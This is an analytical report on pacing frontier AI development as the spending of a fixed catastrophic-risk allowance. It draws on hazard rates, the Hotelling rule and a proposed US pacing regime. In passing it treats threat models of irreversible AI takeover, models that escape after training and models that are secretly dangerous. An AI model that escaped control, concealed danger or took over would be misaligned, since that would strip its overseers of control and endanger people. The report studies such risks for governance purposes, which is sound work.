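# How to spend a fixed allowance of catastrophic AI risk over time

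## What a fixed risk allowance is, and why it resembles an exhaustible resource

A risk allowance is a fixed limit on the total risk of catastrophe that a society will accept from developing artificial intelligence. Catastrophe here means something irreversible, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Every risky step uses up some of the allowance and leaves less for later years. Economists have long studied similar problems with exhaustible resources. The owner of an oil field, for example, has a fixed number of barrels and must decide how many to pump each year. A society with a risk allowance must likewise decide whether to spend it early, late or evenly. This report covers only how to spend an allowance of a given size, because how large it should be is a separate question of ethics and politics.

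On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier"; the software developer Simon Willison later quoted a count of 1,324. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down now. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

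About a week later, the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, released *How to pace the US frontier*. It lists four ways the US government could do the pacing. The government could order a temporary pause. It could require each company to devote minimum shares of its computing power to certain uses, for example 70 percent to serving outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research. It could let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. Or it could limit risk directly, which the group considers the best regime in principle and the hardest to run well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company is about to take, and the government would hold each company below a threshold, such as 1 percent existential risk per month.

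That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which imagines a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate all coding and ends when it beats the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the risk threshold in force, the chance drops to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The remaining risk averages roughly 1 percent per company per month when spread over three frontier companies. The early months would probably be safer than the late ones, so the group would set the maximum for any one month above the average.

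The group admits that 1 percent is enormous. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The 75 percent figure is also far from a consensus. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) cites a forecasting group that put AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

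### From a monthly cap to a total

To turn a monthly cap into a total one needs a measure of risk that adds up properly over time. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative hazard, written H, is the hazard rate added up over a period, or, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe it, the area under the hazard curve. The probability of catastrophe over the period is then

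P = 1 − e^(−H).

Gan, whose model of pacing is based on the AI Futures Project's numbers, gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year. This adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none happened in the earlier months.

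On this scale, the full-speed takeoff's 75 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and the regulated takeoff's 40 percent is 0.511. The rest is calculated here from the group's numbers. If n companies each run at a cap of c per month for T months, then H = ncT. Three companies at 0.01 a month use 0.03 a month in total, so 0.511 lasts about 17 months. The worked example therefore implies an allowance of R ≈ 0.51, and the 1 percent monthly cap fits it only if the takeoff lasts about as long as it would have at full speed.

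The table shows what happens at other lengths.

| Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe if three companies use a cap of 0.01 a month in full | Average monthly hazard per company that keeps the total at 0.511 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30% | 0.0142 |
| 18 months | 42% | 0.0095 |
| 30 months | 59% | 0.0057 |
| 60 months | 83% | 0.0028 |

The 30-month row matters most for the actual proposal. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, so American regulation alone can lengthen the takeoff by roughly a year. If the takeoff stretches from 18 months to 30 and the companies use their full 1 percent throughout, the total risk is 59 percent, well above the 40 percent that the regime was meant to deliver. Two extra companies in an 18-month takeoff would have the same effect. If the total were fixed instead, more months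 or more companies would force the average rate down.

A cap and a total also differ in whether unused risk carries over, which matters more for the choice of a path. Under a 1 percent monthly cap, a company that incurs only 0.2 percent in a quiet month can't use the other 0.8 percent later, because next month's cap is still 1 percent. Under a fixed total, the unused part stays available, perhaps for a month in which the same amount of risk brings much more benefit. Using a unit of risk today therefore means giving up its best later use. Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited stock its scarcity rent.

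The AI Futures Project suggested setting the risk target at whatever the United States can achieve alone, then adjusting it as China regulates or accelerates, so the total it proposed was not fixed. A fixed allowance idealises that proposal by keeping the overall 40 percent constant and letting the monthly rate vary freely.

### Risk from waiting and risk from advancing

Some risks accumulate with time and others with progress, and the path by which the allowance is depleted depends greatly on which kind is using it up. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

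State risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. Asteroids are the standard example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that humanity's hazard of extinction from all natural causes combined is below 1 in 870,000 a year, and two years of exposure to these causes carry twice the risk of one. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from moving to a new condition and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. If training each new generation of AI models carries a cumulative hazard of 0.02, five generations carry a total of 0.10 whether they take two years or ten.

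AI plausibly involves both. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions for as long as it runs, while a stronger model has properties that nobody yet knows when its developers first train it. In the simplest case

H = sT + hA,

where s is the state hazard per year, T the number of years, h the hazard per unit of progress and A the units of progress made. Take s = 0.01, h = 0.02 and five units of progress. Over five years the total is 0.15. Over ten years it is 0.20, for exactly the same progress. Slowing down has made things worse, because it added years of state risk and left the transition risk where it was. Delay saves risk only if something else, such as safety research, lowers s or h in the meantime.

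### How far the comparison with oil holds

A resource is exhaustible if it exists in a fixed stock, does not grow back on any useful timescale, and can be used now or later. Risk spending, r(t), is the amount of the allowance used per year at date t. The sum of r(t) over all dates may not exceed the total allowance, R. A carbon budget, the total emissions compatible with a given limit on warming, has the same form.

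The comparison with emissions is at least ten years old. On 30 September 2016 SquirrelInHell, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, posted *Risk Contracts*, a proposal its author called a crackpot idea. People and machines would hold tradable budgets of risk, much as firms hold permits to emit carbon dioxide. In the example, a person starts with a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of destroying the world, subtracts the estimated risk of every action, and must never let the balance fall below zero. Before transferring part of a budget, the holder must also subtract the risk that the recipient will break the terms. Anyone who creates an intelligent machine must give it a share of their own budget.

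SquirrelInHell sketched a depletion path for an endless chain of AIs, each building its successor. Each AI can receive the same fraction of its parent's risk budget, so the amount spent shrinks with each generation and the total never exceeds the original budget. However, if each unit of safety work cuts the risk by a constant factor, each generation needs a fixed amount more work than the last, and the total work grows with the square of the number of generations.

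An exhaustible resource has a fixed stock. Geology determines how much oil a field holds, but people choose the size of a risk allowance, and their choices differ widely. In the comments, SquirrelInHell suggested 10⁻¹⁵ for each human alive in 2016. That is less than 1 in 100,000 for the whole species, about 50,000 times smaller than the 40 percent in the AI Futures Project's example. One commenter objected that any such number must come from weighing downsides against benefits, so an agent might as well weigh each risk directly, without a budget. This seems right for a single decision-maker. SquirrelInHell replied that many separate agents cannot easily coordinate, and that each might find a 1-in-1,000 risk of destroying the world reasonable for a huge personal gain. That is a good reason for a society to adopt a common limit. But the limit is still less fixed than the amount of oil in a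 field, and developers who expect a government to raise it later have little reason to save their allowance.

Commenters on the post disagreed most sharply about whether the budget can be refilled. The same commenter argued that survival refills it. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday takes a small risk of dying, but if they survive, they have a whole future to risk again on Saturday. SquirrelInHell answered that the budget should count the share of possible futures that an action destroys, and that surviving does not restore them.

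A risk that a society has already survived no longer threatens it. But if the society therefore renews its allowance each time, it has no limit on the total risk it takes. If it accepts a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, survives, and grants itself another allowance of the same size, the probability of catastrophe, as judged from the start, is 64 percent over the two rounds and 78 percent over three. Unlike a natural resource, the allowance can run out only because the society commits at the outset to count risks it has already survived.

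State risk complicates the choice between spending the allowance now and saving it for later. Oil left in the ground is still there next year, and an unspent allowance also keeps if all the risk is transition risk, since a society that stops advancing stops spending. But state risk uses up the allowance even when society stands still. With R = 0.511 and a state hazard of 0.01 a year, five years without progress use up about a tenth of the allowance. Any constant hazard, however small, eventually uses up all of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the equivalent point about survival, which is possible in the long run only if cumulative hazard stays finite. A fixed allowance for all time thus requires a hazard rate that eventually falls towards zero. The alternative is to set an end date after which risk no longer counts. The AI Futures Project's example has one, because its percentages cover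 only the takeoff.

A risk allowance differs from an oil field because nobody owns it. The owner of an oil field has a private reason to save, since a barrel left in the ground can be sold next year. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. A lab that holds back saves some of the allowance for everyone, including rivals who can then use it. No government has taken the owner's place either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on how fast they develop.

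An oil company can meter what it pumps, but nobody can directly measure how much of a risk allowance has been used. A month of AI development that ends without catastrophe looks the same whether it used 0.001 of the allowance or 0.05, and even a long period without catastrophe is weak evidence that little has been used. At a hazard rate of 0.03 a month, a society has a 70 percent chance of getting through a year unharmed; at a tenth of that rate, the chance is 96 percent. The AI Futures Project would therefore rely on forecasts averaged over several assessors, though it concedes that companies will press the assessors to find their systems safe. It is also unclear what the assessors should forecast, because a takeover might count as irreversible once a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only much later, when governments have lost the power to intervene.

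SquirrelInHell thought upper bounds on risk would be enough. Rocket engineers calculate failure rates for components and add duplicates until the risk is low enough, and AI developers could add safeguards in the same way. A sceptic in the comments brought up Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models showed little risk, and warned that people who estimate risk with a model tend to take more of the risks the model leaves out. The rocket comparison holds where engineers know how a part can fail. For an AI system more capable than any before it, an upper bound would also have to cover failures nobody has thought of.

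## Adding up risk: summed probabilities or multiplied chances of survival

Even if assessors could estimate the risk of every step well, a society would still need a rule for combining the estimates. Suppose it plans ten training runs, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Summing the probabilities is the simplest rule and gives 10 percent. Multiplying the chances of survival is more accurate, because a later run can only cause the catastrophe if the earlier ones did not. The chance of surviving all ten runs is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 0.9044, which leaves a 9.56 percent chance of catastrophe. The difference between the rules is small here but large for ten runs at 10 percent each, where the probabilities sum to 100 percent and the true chance of catastrophe is 65 percent.

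A third rule is to convert each step's probability p into cumulative hazard and sum that instead:

H = −ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₂) − … − ln(1 − pₙ)

Total hazard is minus the logarithm of the chance of surviving every step. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so summing hazards gives the same probability of catastrophe as multiplying survival chances. Hazard is easier to work with because the amounts simply add, but it is not itself a probability and can exceed 1. In Gan's scenario, the hazard rate reaches 1.20 a month at the end of a full-speed takeoff. A month at that rate would carry a risk of about 70 percent, not 120 percent.

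| Steps | Summed probabilities | True probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 1% | 10% | 9.56% | 0.1005 |
| Ten of 10% | 100% | 65.1% | 1.054 |
| Forty of 1% | 40% | 33.1% | 0.402 |
| One of 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.511 |
| 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on without end | 10% | 9.54% | 0.1003 |

The endless series comes from *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord, in a passage quoted in the EA Forum post *What is existential security*. Ord wants humanity to set a strict risk budget for its entire future, and calls this budget a "non-renewable resource". If the risk starts at 1 percent a century and shrinks by a tenth every century, humanity has a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. A finite budget can therefore cover infinitely many centuries, as long as the risk shrinks fast enough.

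### Why the sum is always the stricter rule

If two independent steps have probabilities a and b of causing catastrophe, the total risk is a + b − ab. The sum a + b double-counts the case in which both steps would have been fatal, so it can overstate the risk but never understate it. This result, known as Boole's inequality, holds for any number of events, whether or not they are independent.

Engineers who plan routes for robots and aircraft rely on the summing rule. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) limit the chance that a vehicle fails anywhere on its route, then divide that limit among the individual constraints so that the shares sum to no more than the limit. They compare this to allocating a limited resource. Their example is a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 percent for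 the whole race. A good driver stays well clear of the walls on the straights, where going closer saves no time, and takes the risk at the corner, where it saves time. Control engineers still use the summing rule, for instance in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

The rule is only slightly too strict for these engineers, because their limits are small. Ono and colleagues note that users typically want a limit below 1 percent. If many small independent risks sum to 1 percent, the probability that at least one occurs is about 0.995 percent, so almost all of the allowance is used. But the 40 percent limit in the AI Futures Project's example is far larger. With steps of 1 percent, a society that sums probabilities would stop after 40 steps, having run a total risk of only 33 percent. If it summed hazard instead, it could take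 50 steps without exceeding the limit.

The limit and the risks counted against it must be in the same units. A 40 percent limit equals a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Someone who sums probabilities against 0.511 would approve a single step with a 51 percent chance of catastrophe, even though summing is normally the stricter method.

### What a large gamble costs

The three rules also put different prices on large steps. When a society sums probabilities, every percentage point costs the same. When it sums hazard, the cost of a little more risk in a step that already carries probability p is

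dH/dp = 1 / (1 − p).

Raising a step's risk from 0 to 1 percent uses 0.010 of the allowance. Raising it from 40 to 41 percent uses 0.017, and raising it from 90 to 91 percent uses 0.105. A step that is certain to end in catastrophe would use an infinite amount, so no finite allowance permits it. With an allowance of 0.511, a society can take one step with a 40 percent risk or fifty steps with a 1 percent risk each.

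Each percentage point of risk reduces the overall chance of survival by less when the risk is taken in small steps, because a step can cause a catastrophe only if the earlier steps did not. In a single large gamble, every point applies to the full initial chance of survival.

A developer can't save allowance just by relabelling one training run as several stages. If a run with a 10 percent risk is split into ten equal stages and nothing else changes, each stage carries a risk of about 1.05 percent, given that the earlier stages went well. When use of the allowance is measured by the negative logarithm of the chance of survival, the run uses 0.105 whether or not it is split. When probabilities are summed instead, splitting the run raises the total from 10 percent to 10.5 percent. Smaller steps reduce risk only if developers learn something between them that makes the next one safer.

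### Risks that share a cause

Hazard adds exactly only if each charge is the chance of catastrophe given that none has happened earlier. Estimates made separately for each model or developer often don't meet this condition. Gan adds the hazards of three companies to get a joint ceiling of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each company. But frontier companies use similar methods, so a hidden flaw in one company's training is likely to be in the others' too.

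Suppose three companies use the same training method, which has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that makes any model trained with it catastrophic. An assessor who looks at each company alone correctly reports 10 percent every time. The reports sum to 30 percent, and multiplying the survival chances gives 27 percent, but the true risk is 10 percent, because either all three models are catastrophic or none is. Ono and colleagues show that this is the worst case for the summing rule, since the sum of N risks that are really one event is N times too high. If instead each model's 10 percent comes from a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw and a slightly larger chance of a flaw of its own, the true risk is 19 percent.

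The same mistake can happen with a single model over time. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of being secretly dangerous, and assessors examine it ten times without learning anything new. If they count 2 percent at every review, the total comes to 20 percent, or 18 percent if they multiply the chances of survival. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) reports the same problem in robotics. As a planner checks a path at more and more points, the summed risk goes to infinity, and the risk calculated by multiplying survival chances goes to 100 percent, whatever the real danger. The robot may find no path safe enough and freeze. A regulator that moved from monthly to weekly reviews could halt AI development in the same way, with most of the allowance unused. One remedy in robotics is to count, at each point, only the chance of a collision given that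 none has happened before, which is how the hazard rate is defined.

*Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) likewise attributes the summing rule's excess caution to ignoring correlations. Multiplying survival chances isn't a safe substitute when the steps are not independent, because it can understate the risk. Suppose two labs each have a 10 percent chance of building the AI system that takes over the world, and only one system can do so. The true risk is 20 percent, but multiplying survival chances gives a risk of 19 percent. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) uses the sum for this reason. Its planner starts with the overstated risk, then shifts risk between points on the path to offset some of the excess caution.

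For AI, the sum seems a reasonable upper limit when nobody knows how much the risks overlap. But it is an upper limit only if each estimate accounts for the other developers. If assessors rate each company as though it were the only developer, and competition makes all of them cut back on testing, the individual estimates are too low and their sum may be too.

### Uncertain hazards

Assessors will rarely know the hazard of a step. Suppose they think it equally likely that a step carries no hazard or a cumulative hazard of 0.2. The chance of survival is 100 percent in the first case and 81.9 percent in the second, which averages to 90.9 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is 9.1 percent. Converting the average chance of survival back to a hazard gives the correct charge of 0.095. Averaging the two hazards instead would give a charge of 0.1 and overstate the chance of catastrophe as 9.5 percent.

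Greater uncertainty widens the gap. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2, averaging the hazards gives a 65 percent risk, while averaging the chances of survival gives 48 percent. Averaging hazards always overstates the risk, because increasing an already very large hazard barely reduces the chance of survival.

The same calculation appears in research on why people and animals prefer earlier rewards. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou about an animal that stores food without knowing how likely it is to lose the store. The animal should average the survival curves for each possible hazard rate, weighted by the probability of each rate. The averaged curve falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. For one common distribution of beliefs about the rate, the chance of survival to time t is exactly 1/(1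 + kt), where k is the average hazard rate. If k is 0.01 a month, the risk over 100 months is 50 percent, compared with 63 percent if the rate were known to be 0.01.

The curve flattens because a store that has lasted a long time probably faces a low hazard. An unknown hazard that affects many steps acts as a shared cause. If two AI training runs each have an even chance of carrying a hazard of 0 or 0.2, and the same unknown fact decides both, the joint risk is 16.5 percent. If separate facts decide them, the joint risk is 17.3 percent. In the shared case, the first run should count as 0.095 against the allowance and the second as only 0.085, because getting through the first is slight evidence that both are harmless.

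### Thorstad's case against cumulative risk

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that cumulative risk is the wrong quantity to look at, at least when people work out how much good it does to reduce risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines a calculation by Nick Bostrom. If Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years, then lowering the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁸ would save 10⁸ lives on average. That makes a tiny change look enormously valuable. Thorstad replies that the change isn't tiny. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long at a constant level of risk, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many of the people who make such calculations put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, roughly 100,000 times higher. (The paper's other two mistakes are ignoring the risks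 that an intervention leaves in place, and assuming that future populations will be as large as resources allow.)

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply from December 2025, argues that reducing risk remains very valuable even if there is only a modest chance of reaching near-zero risk. The arithmetic seems right, because nobody has to bring about the whole fall in risk alone. Suppose that humanity, if it survives this century, has a 1 percent chance of facing almost no risk afterwards. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point then raises the chance of a very long future by about 10⁻⁴, ten thousand times the change in Bostrom's example. The disagreement is about how likely such a safe period is.

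Most of Thorstad's argument does not affect a risk allowance, because keeping to a limit does not require multiplying a change in risk by the number of future lives. Cumulative hazard also avoids the distortion that Thorstad objects to. A constant risk of 20 percent a century for a billion years and a 10⁻⁸ chance of survival both give a probability of catastrophe of almost exactly 100 percent, but the cumulative hazard is 2.2 million in the first case and 18.4 in the second.

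Thorstad's other objection is harder to answer. People alive now can influence the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but cumulative risk also depends on later generations they cannot control. If the goal is one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, it would take 100,000 later generations with no risk to make up for it. Those generations would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and nobody alive today could punish them for exceeding the budget. This is a serious problem for Ord's budget, which covers the whole future, but a much smaller one for an allowance that covers a takeoff of 18 or 30 months, because the same government could manage it throughout.

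### When to charge a risk

Some risks cause harm long after a developer takes them. A model trained in March might escape in April and cause a catastrophe in December. The calculations that follow count risk when a society takes it, because by the time the harm occurs there is nothing left to decide. The whole hazard of the March training run therefore counts in March. State risk counts month by month, for as long as the dangerous condition lasts. From here on, risk spending, r(t), means the cumulative hazard a society takes on per year.

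Each charge is −ln(1 − p), where p is the best estimate at the time of the step's probability of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet and everything learned so far. If December passes safely, its charge still counts against the allowance, though the society may use what it has learned to estimate the risk of the next step. Even if estimates change along the way, the probability of catastrophe, judged from the start, is at most 1 − e^(−R), as long as the estimates are right on average and the total charge never exceeds R however events turn out.

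## The Hotelling rule applied to risk

In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling published "The Economics of Exhaustible Resources", which is still the starting point for deciding how fast to use up a fixed stock. *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois, 2009) describes the paper as a response to conservationists of the time, who claimed that private markets would exhaust mines and oil fields too quickly. Hotelling argued that competing owners would extract at the best rate for society if their property rights were secure, extraction harmed nobody else, and the interest rate matched the rate at which society discounts the future.

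An oil owner can sell a barrel now or keep it for later. Suppose the net price, which is the price minus the cost of extracting one more barrel, is $50 and the interest rate is 5 percent. An owner who sells now and invests the $50 has $52.50 in a year. If owners expect next year's net price to be only $51, they all sell now, and today's price falls. If they expect $55, they hold their oil back, and today's price rises. The market settles only when owners don't mind which year they sell in, so next year's net price must be $52.50. In general, the net price must rise at the rate of interest. This net price is called the scarcity rent, and competition would push it to zero if oil were unlimited.

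Nobody owns a risk allowance, so no market will lead to the right rate of spending over time, but a planner who controls the whole allowance can reason as the owner of an exhaustible resource would.

### The best path for a fixed allowance

The version for risk is worked out here directly from Hotelling's reasoning. Let B(r) be the benefit a society gets in a year from risk spending r. Each further unit of risk in the same year brings less than the one before, because the society takes the most valuable risks first. It chooses the path r(t) that makes total discounted benefits,

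∫ e^(−ρt) B(r(t)) dt,

as large as possible, while total spending, ∫ r(t) dt, stays at or below R. Economics students know this as the "cake eating" problem, which QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I* sets out for a cake eaten over an endless series of periods.

Moving a tiny amount of risk from one date to another leaves the total unchanged. If the last unit of risk brings more discounted benefit in 2040 than in 2030, the society gains by moving some spending from 2030 to 2040, and it keeps gaining until the two are equal. On the best path, then, the discounted marginal benefit is the same at every date:

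e^(−ρt) B′(r(t)) = λ, or B′(r(t)) = λe^(ρt).

Here λ is the scarcity rent today. The rent at date t is λe^(ρt), so it rises at the discount rate, just as the net price of oil rises at the rate of interest.

To get an actual schedule one must say how quickly the marginal benefit falls. Suppose it is proportional to r^(−η). With η = 1, doubling a year's risk spending halves the value of the next unit, and with η = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. For the rent to rise at ρ, spending must fall at the rate ρ/η, and the only such path that adds up to R is

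r(t) = (ρ/η) R e^(−ρt/η).

The society spends a fixed fraction, ρ/η, of its remaining risk allowance. This path doesn't depend on the overall size of the benefits, so two people who agree on R, ρ and η would choose the same path even if one thinks AI will be worth a hundred times more than the other does.

A society that accepts a 10 percent total risk of catastrophe has a cumulative hazard allowance of R = 0.105. With ρ = 3 percent and η = 1, its hazard rate starts at 0.0032 a year, or about a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year.

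| Year | Risk spending per year | Allowance left | Scarcity rent (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0032 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 74% | 1.3 |
| 23 | 0.0016 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 5% | 20 |

The society uses half the allowance in the first 23 years, and the rent doubles over the same period. If η were 2, it would start using the allowance at half the rate, and the first half would last 46 years. If η were close to zero, so that the tenth unit of risk in a year was worth almost as much as the first, the society would use nearly everything at once, because only discounting would determine the timing. The example also assumes that a unit of risk yields the same benefits every year; if benefits grow, the society has a reason to wait.

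Discounting barely matters over a period as short as the takeoff in the AI Futures Project's example. Spreading that example's allowance of 0.511 over 18 months with the same ρ and η gives a path that starts at 0.0290 a month and ends at 0.0277. The rule then amounts to using risk in the months when it brings the most benefit.

### Getting the level right

*Why wait?* (2026), a review of timing problems in biology, economics and machine learning, explains that Hotelling's rule determines how fast the rent grows, while the size of the stock determines its level. A regulator can therefore follow the rule and still set the wrong rent. If a regulator in the example above starts with half the correct rent and raises it by 3 percent every year, spending is twice what it should be at every date until the allowance runs out after 23 years. A regulator who starts with twice the correct rent and raises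 it at the same rate never uses half the allowance.

A related criticism is that the rule fails to answer the question Hotelling posed. *A note on the logical inconsistency of the Hotelling Rule* (2023) points out that a company facing such a price path is indifferent between all extraction schedules, so the price path can't determine which is best. This is correct for a single small company. It doesn't affect a planner with diminishing benefits, because only one amount of spending in each year makes the marginal benefit equal the rent. But it does matter if the planner only announces a price for risk and leaves the timing to developers. Developers who are indifferent about timing may all use the allowance in the same year, so the planner would also have to keep a running total.

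### What the rent is for

Once a regulator knows the current rent, it can judge proposals one at a time without recalculating the whole path. If a developer proposes a step with probability p of catastrophe, the regulator multiplies the step's hazard, −ln(1 − p), by the rent. It approves the step only if the benefits to society, after all other costs, exceed that amount. Governments can use a carbon price in a similar way to ration emissions.

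Suppose that doubling the risk taken in a year always brings the 10 percent society another $100 billion of benefits, an invented figure. The starting rent is then about $46 billion per 0.001 of hazard, so a training run with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe must bring at least $46 billion of benefits. The same run would have to bring at least $91 billion if it took place 23 years later, and $205 billion if it took place 50 years later.

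The charge for a given amount of risk rises over time, but its present value is the same at every date because the rise exactly offsets the discounting. The charge therefore gives no reason to hurry a project or delay it, and the timing depends on the project's own benefits. A run that would bring $60 billion whenever it happened should go ahead now, because waiting would only delay the benefits, and after about nine years the charge would exceed them. A run that fails the test today can pass later only if its benefits grow by more than 3 percent a year or its risk falls.

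The simple test works only for small steps. A run with a 5 percent risk would use nearly half the allowance. At the starting rent the charge would be $2.3 trillion, but using that much allowance makes the rest scarcer and almost doubles the rent. The true cost, measured by the benefits society gives up at all later dates, is $3.2 trillion. A regulator who charged the starting rent for every unit would approve some very large gambles that should be rejected.

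Nobody has estimated such a rent for AI with any confidence. Gan comes closest to supplying what an estimate would need, with a model in which a lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. In one policy, the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. This leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe under the most pessimistic assumption about safety research that still lets the lab keep its promises on risk and delay. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. But Gan doesn't convert between the risk and the lost services, so the model has no price of risk.

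### A risk-free substitute

In the basic example the allowance never quite runs out, because the first sliver of risk in any year is worth an unlimited amount. This is unrealistic if a society can get the same benefits more safely at some finite cost. *The Allocation of Energy Resources* (Nordhaus, 1973) calls such a substitute a "backstop technology". Its example is electricity, which a country can generate from cheap but limited petroleum or from expensive but practically unlimited nuclear fuel. The country uses the petroleum first. When the petroleum runs out, the price of electricity equals the cost of nuclear power, and the rent on petroleum at any earlier date is that final price discounted back.

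For AI, the backstop might be a way of building systems that developers can prove safe, or slower research by people with weaker AI tools. Suppose it costs K to replace one unit of hazard. The rent can never rise above K, because the society would rather pay for the substitute. On the best path it reaches K at the moment the allowance runs out. If the allowance ran out earlier, while the rent was still below K, the society would have done better to save some risk and buy less of the expensive substitute. If some were left when the rent reached K, it would have been too cautious before. With η = 1, the date of exhaustion is

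T = (1/ρ) ln(1 + K/λ₀),

where λ₀ is the starting rent without a substitute, $46 billion per 0.001 of hazard in the example.

| Cost of the substitute per 0.001 of hazard | Starting rent per 0.001 | Spending at the start, per year | Allowance runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None available | $46 billion | 0.0032 | Never |
| $456 billion | $41 billion | 0.0035 | 80 years |
| $183 billion | $37 billion | 0.0040 | 54 years |
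| $91 billion | $30 billion | 0.0047 | 37 years |
| $46 billion | $23 billion | 0.0063 | 23 years |

A cheaper substitute makes the society take more risk now because it has less reason to save the allowance for later. *From Hotelling to Backstop Technology* reaches the same result for resource suppliers, where a substitute, or backstop, lowers the resource's price and speeds up its exhaustion.

A society that counts on the $46 billion substitute spends its risk allowance at twice the rate, so if the substitute doesn't work after 23 years, the society must stop taking risks altogether or break its limit. Past energy forecasts give reason for caution. Nordhaus proposed breeder reactors or nuclear fusion as the backstop. More than forty years later, Fouquet (2015), in *The allocation of energy resources in the very long run*, noted that people still saw breeders as very expensive and that fusion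 could not realistically count as a backstop at all. Once the AI risk allowance is gone, new systems must be safe and the risky systems already in use must stop adding state risk too.

The rent is also very sensitive to the date of the switch. In Nordhaus's example, where demand doesn't respond to price, doubling the stock doubles the time until the switch. If the rent was a tenth of the backstop's cost, doubling the stock reduces it to a hundredth of that cost.

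### How the rule has fared for minerals

Mineral prices have mostly not behaved as the simple rule predicts. Livernois reports that Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse found no rising trend in real mineral prices between 1870 and 1957, even though extraction accelerated for decades. Schmidt (1988), in *Hotelling's Rule Repealed?*, likewise found that the real prices of important exhaustible resources had not risen over the previous century. A 1982 study by the economist Margaret Slade seemed to support the rule. Many of the eleven metals and fuels Slade studied had become cheaper until the 1960s and then more expensive, as one would expect if better technology at first outweighed growing scarcity. But a later analysis of the same commodities found more falling trends than rising ones, interrupted by sudden jumps. Prices then rose between 2001 and 2007, copper by 26 percent a year, which Livernois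 considers too fast for Hotelling's rule to explain.

Prices are a poor test of the rule, however, because it is about the rent, which may be a small part of the price. Nordhaus gives an example with an interest rate of 10 percent and a rent that starts at 5 percent of the price. The price rises by only 8 percent in the first decade and 19 percent in the second, but by 112 percent in the fifth. Someone looking at the first twenty years of prices would see little sign of scarcity.

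Economists have therefore tried to estimate the rent, with mixed results. Scott Farrow used monthly records from an underground mine and found that the rent behaved as if the interest rate were negative. Denise Young found that data from 14 Canadian copper mines also contradicted the rule. Slade and Henry Thille reanalyzed Young's data, allowing for the compensation owners want for holding an asset with a volatile price. They could no longer reject the rule, but they warned that their test would rarely have rejected it even if it were false. In the Canadian nickel industry, the rent was at most about 5 percent of the metal's value, and most of the gap between price and cost came from the dominant producer's market power. Hotelling's basic model also implies that a barrel of oil in the ground is worth today's net price, but the oil economist Morris Adelman found that reserves sold for about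 half that.

The best result comes from a study by Livernois, Thille and Xianqiang Zhang of old-growth forests in the US Pacific Northwest. The trees are several hundred years old, so they are effectively non-renewable. Logging companies bid at public auctions for the right to cut them, and the winning bid measures the rent almost directly. The bids implied a plausible interest rate of 8.6 percent, although this test too had little power to reject the rule. Livernois suspects that the rule did better for timber partly because the expected stock hardly changed, whereas mining companies keep revising their estimates of what is underground.

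### Which of these failures carry over to risk

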